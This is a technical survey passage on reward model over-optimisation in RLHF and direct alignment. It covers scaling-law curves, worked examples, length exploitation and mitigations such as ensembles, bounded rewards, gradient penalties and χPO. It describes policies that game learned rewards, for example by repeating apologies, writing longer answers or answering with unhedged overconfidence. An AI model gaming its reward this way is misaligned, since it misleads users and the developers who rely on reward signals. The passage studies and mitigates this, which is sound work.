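Some published scores for DPO models leave out the reference model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a common workaround for when that model isn't available, which is to set the reference probability to 1 for every response. The score is then beta times the policy's log-probability instead of a log-ratio, and it falls with every extra token. A poor result could therefore reflect the missing reference model rather than a fault in the implicit reward.

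Scalar models also rank responses less accurately when the wording changes. Wu and colleagues altered RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the correct ranking unchanged, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors and putting quotation marks around the text. They tested ten leading reward models, seven with a scalar output and three that generate a judgement, and all of them lost accuracy. The accuracy of a scalar model they trained fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on chat. Paraphrasing alone lowered it by 5 percentage points on chat and 12 on safety, so the perfect score in Razin and colleagues' paraphrase test isn't typical.

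Training can reduce this weakness. When Wu and colleagues added a training term that pushes the scores of a response and its paraphrase together, the total drop in accuracy on chat shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points. The model also became more robust to changes unseen in training, such as typing errors, but its accuracy on the original chat pairs fell by about 3 points.

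## Over-optimising a scalar reward model

A reward model that ranks three quarters of held-out pairs correctly can still ruin a policy, because optimisation exploits its errors. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both favour high-scoring responses, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As the developer selects more strongly for high scores, more overrated responses are selected. Over-optimisation begins when the learned reward keeps rising but the gold reward stalls or falls.

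*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates over-optimisation with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A language model answered it many times, and a small reward model picked the answer it scored highest.

| Answers sampled | Answer with the highest learned reward | Learned reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
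| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The reward model gave the highest score to the correct answer when there were ten candidates, but to a wrong answer, "tornado", when there were a hundred. The gold reward came from a larger reward model, which also makes mistakes. It scored "pothole" above the better answer, "sponge".

Reinforcement learning adds a feedback loop in which each update makes overrated responses more likely, so the reward model has to score text that is less and less like its training data. The reward model stays fixed, so its errors go uncorrected. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept producing apologies until training collapsed.

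Random errors alone would do less damage. Suppose that gold rewards and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses then scores about 4.6 above average, but half of that is error, so its gold reward is about 2.3 above average. Sampling more responses still raises the gold reward, but half as fast as the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the eventual fall mainly to responses outside the training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

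### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters would take many labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, with either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's responses.

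They measured the distance from the initial policy as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-n sampling, they used the formula $\mathrm{KL} = \log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 6 nats for 1,000 responses and 10 nats for 60,000. With the initial policy's average gold reward set to 0, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

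The paper calls the coefficients $a$ and $b$ alpha and beta, but its beta is unrelated to the KL coefficient beta. Each method has its own $a$ and $b$. Roughly, $a$ measures how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ measures how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it.

The peak is where the slope is zero. The slope is $a - 2bd$ for best-of-n sampling and $a - b - b\log d$ for reinforcement learning.

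| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

(A caption in the paper gives the maximum gold reward for best-of-n as $a/(2b)$, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold reward for best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25, at a distance of 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 responses. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold reward for reinforcement learning peaks at 1.48, at 55 nats. These coefficients are only illustrative, but they reproduce the finding that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two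 methods. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal learned rewards, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be exact near the start, because its slope there is infinite. Alternatives without this flaw either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

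### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ under both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every reward model size, so the benefit of a larger reward model was due entirely to its smaller $b$. The peak is very sensitive to $b$. In the example above, cutting $b$ by a tenth, from 0.20 to 0.18, raises the peak by about a quarter and nearly doubles the KL divergence at which it occurs.

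More preference data also helped, though the pattern was less clean. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.693.

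A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In these experiments, the KL penalty, which is meant to prevent over-optimisation, worked like early stopping. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the learned reward but left the gold reward unchanged, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

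Another option is to collect new labels and retrain the reward model during training. If $k$ rounds divide the distance equally and the coefficients stay the same, the formula predicts an additional gold reward of $b\,d \log k$. Retraining reduces only the damage described by $b$, not the random errors that lower $a$.

### Wrong order, wrong size and different units

A learned reward can differ from the gold reward in how it ranks the responses, in how far apart it scores them, or only in its units. Pairwise accuracy detects only differences in ranking.

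Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, equally likely under the reference model. The gold rewards of 999 of them are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the last is slightly worse than all of them. The reward model scores the 999 correctly but may overrate the bad one. The table shows the optimal policy for each set of scores at a beta of 0.2.

| Scores | Pairwise accuracy | Probability of the bad response | Average gold reward |
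|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | almost 0 | 1.80 |
| Bad response scores 2.01 | 99.8% | 1% | 1.78 |
| Bad response scores 4 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 0.01 |
| All correct, then tripled | 100% | almost 0 | 1.93 |

The reference model's average gold reward is 1.00. In the second and third rows, the reward model ranks the responses identically and gets only 999 of 499,500 pairs wrong. A test on 200 random pairs would find no mistakes two times out of three. But a score of 2.01 does almost no harm, while a score of 4 makes the policy far worse than it was before training. Tripling all the scores only changes their units, and tripling beta would cancel the effect.

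Best-of-n sampling picks the bad response whenever it is among the samples, whether it scores 2.01 or 4. The chance of this is 1% with 10 samples and 63% with 1,000. Reinforcement learning also has to sample the bad response before it can exploit it, which is one reason the damage may appear only after long training.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the highest scores. The paper assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the reward model's only errors are in how it orders responses. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy then gives 63% of its probability to the top tenth of scores and less than 1% to the bottom half, so mistakes among poor responses hardly matter. But the policy collapses only if bad responses score above good ones. If the reward model completely reverses the order of the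 best 10%, the paper's formula still gives the policy a 90% win rate against the reference model as beta approaches zero.

A bad response can also harm training without getting the top score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near such a response if its score lies between the policy's current average and the score of the best response.

### Reward models that generalise better

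The most direct remedy is a reward model that makes fewer mistakes on unfamiliar responses. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) observe that a new, randomly initialised head can distort what the language model has already learned. They keep the original output matrix next to the new head and train both on the same hidden representations. The new head learns to rank responses, while a second loss term preserves the model's ability to generate text. The simplest version of this term, which raises the probability of the chosen responses, worked best overall.

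The table shows accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 40,000 pairs. The last two columns are tests on unfamiliar data.

| Reward model | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Three standard models combined | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| Regularised | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

With 400,000 pairs, regularisation added about 1 point on familiar data but 6 points on HHH-Alignment. It also helped during optimisation. When 7-billion-parameter reward models were used to choose among up to 405 responses, the regularised one reached a gold reward of 1.5 and the standard one 0.5. Under PPO, the gold reward soon began to fall with the standard models but kept rising with the regularised ones. However, all these gold rewards came from a single fine-tuned Mistral model, and the 7-billion-parameter reward models were also built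 on Mistral, so they may share some of its errors. The sum-to-zero penalty of Hong and colleagues is also meant to improve generalisation.

### Ensembles

Reward models trained separately may not all overrate the same responses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores: take the mean, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean. The mean offers little protection against a very large error. If one of three models scores the bad response 12 and the other two score it 0, the lowest score is 0 but the mean is 4, which is enough to ruin the policy in the example above.

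Taking the lowest score in an ensemble fails only if every model overrates the response, which can easily happen when the models all learn from the same pairs and start from the same language model. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, ensembles reduced over-optimisation, especially when they used the lowest score, but they did worse than a single regularised model and needed three times the resources to train.

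### Bounded rewards

If the damage comes from the size of a few scores, capping them should help. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, train the policy on

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\big)$$

where $y_0$ is a response from the reference model. This is the log-sigmoid transformation described earlier, without the logarithm. They call it Preference as Reward (PAR), and it always lies between 0 and 1.

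They compared PAR with other remedies by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy with PPO. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained policy's responses to those of the starting policy, after correcting for length.

| Reward used for training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Centred and divided by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
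| Log-sigmoid transformation | 47.6% |
| Score from a model averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Dividing by the standard deviation, which is essentially a change of units, didn't help. Clipping didn't help either, probably because its limits follow the running mean, so the upper limit rises with the scores.

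Bounding the reward still can't correct a wrong ranking of responses. In the example with 1,000 responses, suppose the reference response scores 1. PAR then cuts the optimal policy's probability of writing the overrated response from 99.5% to 0.8%. But it also shrinks the ordinary differences in reward between responses to at most a quarter of their size. If the developer lowers beta from 0.2 to 0.05 to compensate, the probability rises to 42%.

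Part of PAR's benefit may also come from bounding the reward, which helps PPO's value network predict the average reward. This is hard when rewards are very large. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no value network. It only slightly improved the best checkpoint in each run. Its main advantage was that the policy stayed good for longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

### Gradient regularisation

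Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change the policy's training and leave the reward model alone. They argue that true quality varies smoothly, so a sharp peak in the learned reward, where a tiny change to the response causes a large jump in the score, is probably an error. To steer the policy away from such peaks, they subtract a penalty from the objective:

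$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\big] - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

Here $J$ is the average learned reward, $\nabla J$ is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that small changes to the policy would change the reward a lot. Estimating the penalty requires a second gradient computation. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

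The policies are Qwen 2.5 models trained on general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The table shows win rates against the dataset's reference answers.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
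| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets regularly replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets, too, lead training to flatter regions of the reward, where the reward model agreed better with a gold model. In a summarisation task, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed KL penalty matched this.

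The gradient penalty helps with errors that are large and narrow, like the single overrated response in the example, but not with broad ones. A reward model that overrates every kind of apology may have a wide, flat peak, and the penalty could even push the policy towards it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not see it in their experiments. Their theory also assumes that responses vary continuously, which is not true of text.

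### Do the 2022 curves still hold?

The rise and fall recurs with newer models, but not in every run. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, PPO on raw scores collapsed with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 policies, but a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy kept improving gradually. The formulas have been tested less. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to direct alignment in 2024, but the newer reward model studies described here do not refit $a$ and $b$.

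Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, come closest to a replication. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and sampled 8,192 responses for each test prompt. Their aim was to find how the peak depends on $M$, the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had left without a formula. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain in gold reward can't exceed

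$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first part agrees with the 2022 curves, in which the gold reward initially rises roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The second part says that a limited dataset supports only a limited gain, however far the policy moves. Data buys improvement slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by only 37%.

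In the experiments, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak for the smallest reward model, and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the peak grows slowly than that it follows the square root. Aouad and colleagues added data by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so part of the gain may come from more varied prompts. They selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, so they did not test the reinforcement-learning curve.

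In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with online DPO, but their reward models were language models that compare two stories and pick the better one without giving a scalar score. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than judges that did not, yet they produced policies with a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. One 4-billion-parameter policy trained by a reasoning judge rose to 803 Elo points according to the gold model, then dropped to 501. In another test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

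The effect of policy size also looked different from what Gao and colleagues found in 2022. With a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best when the recorded runs ended at about step 460. But Gao and colleagues compared policies by KL divergence, not training steps, and a larger policy might simply reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

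## Over-optimising a policy that is its own reward model

With a scalar reward model, over-optimisation appears when the learned reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Direct alignment does not show this divergence, because any policy is already the best one for its own implicit reward. As shown earlier, the policy's average implicit reward over its own responses equals the KL penalty, so reward minus penalty is zero throughout training, whether the responses get better or worse.

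Training lowers the loss on the preference pairs, but that loss is computed on responses already in the dataset, so it can miss a decline in the responses the policy generates. Researchers therefore judge those responses separately and plot their quality against the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. A policy is over-optimised if further training increases this divergence and makes its responses worse.

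### Quality against KL divergence

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues plotted these curves for DPO, IPO and SLiC. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts, and trained them on 92,000 preference pairs. They tried seven values of beta for each loss, and each run made one pass through the data. At several points during each run, the policy summarised 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those in the dataset.

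For DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference model, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately and stayed well below those of the larger models. IPO's squared loss is meant to limit over-optimisation. It kept the KL divergence lower than the other losses did at the same beta, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation. SLiC performed much like DPO.

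With small betas, the win rate in most runs of the largest model peaked after about a quarter of the data, then fell while the KL divergence kept growing. No policy had trained on the same pair twice by then, so repeated passes through the data can't explain the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the reinforcement-learning formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for scalar reward models, using the win rate in place of the gold reward. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, which is the form of the 2022 formula for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well. The data support a rise and fall in the win rate but don't show which formula best describes it.

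Under DPO and SLiC, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models were better at both ranking and writing, and it disappeared among models of the same size. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy may therefore keep an over-optimised one.

A win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small dip between two checkpoints could easily be noise. GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers. The Pythia models were small, but the pattern is not limited to them. Rafailov and colleagues saw it with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on dialogue data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports that DPO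 also improved and then declined with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and that stopping at the lowest validation loss didn't give the best checkpoint.

### How probability reaches unseen responses

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the decline happens partly because the preference pairs don't fully determine the policy. In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. One label ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$, and another ranks $y_2$ above $y_1$. If the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probabilities, whatever probability it gives $y_3$.

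| Probability of $y_1$ | Probability of $y_2$ | Probability of $y_3$ | Loss per label | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.693 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | almost 0 | 0.693 | 0.41 nats |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% | 0.693 | 1.04 nats |

If $y_3$ is gibberish, the last policy is useless, yet it fits the labels as well as the other two.

The loss allows this outcome but doesn't push towards it. If training starts from the reference model and uses both labels in the same step, their gradients cancel and the policy doesn't change. Something else has to move the probability, such as weights shared across responses or the order of the training pairs.

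The small recurrent network in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, could produce 27 sequences. At each of three betas, most of the probability that left the preference pair went to a few sequences outside the data. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings gave noticeably different results, as one would expect if many policies fit the data equally well.

A scalar reward model fitted to the two contradictory labels would score $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally, and its loss would also not determine the score of $y_3$. If training lowers the scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$, the score of $y_3$ can stay the same or fall with them, whereas a policy that makes $y_1$ and $y_2$ less likely has to make $y_3$ more likely because its probabilities must sum to one.

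RLHF can still fail here, because policy training depends on the differences between the three scores. At a beta of 1, $y_3$ gets a probability of 91% if its score is 3 above the other two, and 2% if its score is 3 below. The result therefore depends on how well the reward model generalises to $y_3$. RLHF does at least score $y_3$ whenever the policy generates it, whereas DPO never samples from the policy, so its loss stays the same when $y_3$ becomes likely.

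Rafailov and colleagues suggest a second cause, based on the value of an unfinished response. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to finish a response in either of two ways, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. By the formula given earlier, the unfinished response has a value of 0.62 at a beta of 1 and 0.93 at a beta of 0.1. If the reward of 1 is an error on an ending that isn't in the data, a small beta passes nearly all of that error on to the tokens that lead to that ending. This could explain why a policy can rank pairs well and still write badly, but Rafailov and colleagues did not test it directly.

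### Length exploitation

In many preference datasets, the chosen responses are slightly longer than the rejected ones. They average 80 tokens against 76 in the HH-RLHF dialogues, and 38 against 35 in the Reddit summaries. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on each dataset and found that DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long. Smaller betas produced longer answers.

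They attribute this to the implicit reward. It had almost no correlation with length on the dataset's responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own responses. Part of this correlation follows from the definition of the implicit reward. The average log-ratio of a token sampled from the policy is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. The policy's longer responses therefore tend to get more implicit reward even if the policy doesn't favour long responses. In line with this, the correlation persisted in policies that Park and colleagues had trained with a length penalty. The doubling of length is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the correlation is.

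Their penalty subtracts $\alpha$ times the number of tokens from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation with this change replaces the implicit margin $\hat m$ in the loss with

$$\hat m + \alpha\,\big(|y_c| - |y_r|\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 to the margin at the start of training, which lowers the gradient weight from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The policy therefore learns more from pairs where raters preferred the shorter response.

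At a given beta, the penalty made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate. With the penalty, Park and colleagues could also use smaller betas without making answers longer. The resulting policies had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries than runs with a beta of 0.5 and the same average answer length, despite larger KL divergences.

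On dialogue, the penalty also changed the course of training. Answers from standard DPO nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of the first pass through the data, and the win rate peaked at that point. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two passes. The final policy beat the standard DPO policy with less than 40% of its KL divergence and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that the early peak reflects GPT-4's bias towards long answers.

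Length is only one feature that a policy can exploit. When Rafailov and colleagues added the same penalty to their summarisation runs, the win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the decline may have been worse.

### When fixing one bias worsens another

Penalising length can also encourage a policy to exploit something else. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a scalar reward and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. As the penalty increased, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

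Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift, though how it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models treat unhedged answers as confident. But shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy by itself.

Over-optimisation may also lead to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty could favour them. However, the researchers found no significant change in flattery in the GRPO runs.

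Testing the corrected reward on a fixed set of responses can't reveal such a shift. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction that succeeds, one that moves the exploitation elsewhere and one that goes too far can all give identical results on such a test, even if it includes the true reward. The outcome depends on what the policy writes after training, and therefore on the reference model. A fixed test set may not represent those responses. To tell the three cases apart, researchers have to train policies with and without the correction, then measure response quality and the other features the policies might exploit.

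None of the 30 published corrections in their survey, including the one by Park and colleagues, has all of this evidence. Lamparth and colleagues extend their theory to implicit rewards, but their training experiment used only a scalar reward.

### A penalty that grows faster

Over-optimisation could mean that the preference pairs contain too little information, or that algorithms use the information badly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for the second explanation and blame the KL penalty for being too weak. They measure how well the data cover a policy with the coefficient

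$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose the reference model gives each of 1,000 responses a probability of 0.1%. A policy spread evenly over 100 of them has a coefficient of 10 and a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. A policy that puts 99% on a single response has a coefficient of 980 and a KL divergence of 6.8 nats, so its coefficient is 98 times as large but its KL penalty is only about three times as large. The second policy's quality is much harder to estimate because it depends almost entirely on one response that is rare in the data.

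Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), adds a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which grows in proportion to $C - 1$. Solving the new objective for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,(t + \log t), \qquad t = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

up to an offset for each prompt. DPO has only the $\log t$, so the change takes one line of code. At a beta of 0.1, if a response's probability stays the same, a response with a reward 1 higher becomes 22,000 times as likely under DPO's formula and about 9 times as likely under χPO's.

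The table compares the optimal policies under both penalties for the example from the previous section, where the worst of 1,000 responses gets a score of 4.

| Penalty | Beta | Probability of the bad response | Average gold reward | Average gold reward if all scores were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.2 | 99.5% | 0.01 | 1.80 |
| KL and chi-squared | 0.2 | 1.2% | 1.57 | 1.58 |
| KL and chi-squared | 0.07 | 3.3% | 1.73 | 1.78 |

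When the scores are correct, the additional penalty reduces the reward somewhat at the same beta. Lowering beta recovers most of this loss, and the bad response remains unlikely.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Comparable guarantees for DPO require data that cover every policy the network could represent. The proof for χPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reference model wrote both responses in every pair. For general preferences, they show that no algorithm can have this guarantee. χPO does little to stop the chosen response's probability from falling, because $\log t$ dominates the formula when $t$ is small.

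### Pessimism without knowing the source of the data

Many datasets break the assumption about the reference model. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from GPT-4 and many other models, and outsiders can't compute GPT-4's probabilities for them. Barla and colleagues therefore designed PEPO, a method that works without information about where the responses came from. It splits the pairs into equal parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. For each response, it then corrects each policy's probability for that policy's offset, takes the lowest, and rescales the results to add up to one.

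Without the correction, if one policy gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 60%, 5% and 35%, the lower values for each response are 60%, 5% and 10%. These rescale to 80%, 7% and 13%, so the combined policy favours the first response, on which both policies agree.

Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO, like χPO, needs good coverage only of the policy it is compared with. But the proof treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for every response, and the required number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of possible responses. The proof also requires more policies than they used. For a single prompt with three responses and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives 19 policies, while the experiments with real language models worked best with two or three. Most of those experiments also combined the policies token by token,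 which is faster than the exact method in the proof.

On UltraFeedback, PEPO's win rate levelled off, while DPO's declined. The table shows how often each method's best checkpoint beat the starting model on AlpacaEval 2. DPO+SFT adds a term to the DPO loss that raises the probability of responses like those in the data.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
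| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The disadvantage is that generating a response requires running every policy in the ensemble.

Huang and colleagues show that DPO+SFT can fail to prevent over-optimisation unless the network can represent every mixture of two policies that it can represent individually, which is not true of language models. Yet the extra term in DPO+SFT has a counterpart in RLHF. In *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) fit a scalar reward while penalising it for the highest value that any policy could get from it. This lowers the rewards of responses that the data don't cover. Rewriting the objective in terms of the policy turns the penalty into the DPO+SFT term. They prove that both versions lead to the same policy if the optimisation is exact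 and the policies considered are those that the permitted rewards produce. Pessimism about unfamiliar responses is therefore possible with either kind of reward.

### Labelling new responses with a frozen implicit reward

Direct alignment usually differs from RLHF in that it uses an implicit reward and trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. Freezing a trained policy and its reference model separates these two differences, because the models' log-ratio can then score new responses just as a scalar reward model does.

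*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a DPO policy further using its own implicit rewards. The method, DICE, samples 16 responses to each prompt from the policy. The responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards form a new preference pair for another round of DPO, with the current policy as the new reference model. In the next round, the implicit reward is based on the log-ratio between the two latest policies.

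These labels contain no new judgements. Training a policy perfectly on its own implicit reward, with itself as the new reference model and the same beta, would produce the policy described earlier, whose implicit margins are doubled. Each round would move the policy further in the direction it had already taken, so any errors would grow too.

DICE limits this in two ways. It penalises length in the scores so that the chosen responses are not longer on average than the rejected ones. Without the penalty, they were 1,031 characters longer. It also mixes in the original data, which supplies half of the training pairs in the best setting. The table compares DICE's length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with those from further DPO training on the original pairs alone.

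| Training | Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting DPO policy | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| Original pairs, one more round | 13.4% | 20.2% |
| Original pairs, two more rounds | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| DICE, one round | 19.0% | 25.1% |
| DICE, two rounds | 20.7% | 27.6% |

The second round on the original pairs badly damaged the Zephyr policy, while DICE kept improving both policies. Much of the gain came from the length penalty. One round of DICE using only new pairs took Zephyr to 18.9% with the penalty and 13.3% without it. Chen and colleagues did not see continued improvement beyond three rounds.

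Chen and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model on the full UltraFeedback dataset, starting from the same fine-tuned model as Zephyr. On 500 pairs of responses written by the Zephyr policy, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time and the scalar model 62.4%. This goes against the experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which a scalar model's labels improved a smaller policy more than an implicit reward's labels did. An implicit reward may have an advantage on text from its own policy. But Zephyr was a finished public model, while the scalar model came from a standard recipe, so tuning could also explain the difference. Chen and colleagues did not train a policy on the scalar model's labels.

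### Scoring unfinished solutions

Researchers also use implicit rewards to score each step of a mathematical solution without labelling the steps individually. They train the log-ratio to predict whether complete solutions are correct, then use each step's part of it as that step's score. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that labels for complete solutions, like preference pairs, constrain only the total log-ratio, so a wrong step can get a high score.

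Their alternative keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every point in the solution. After $t$ tokens, the score is

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

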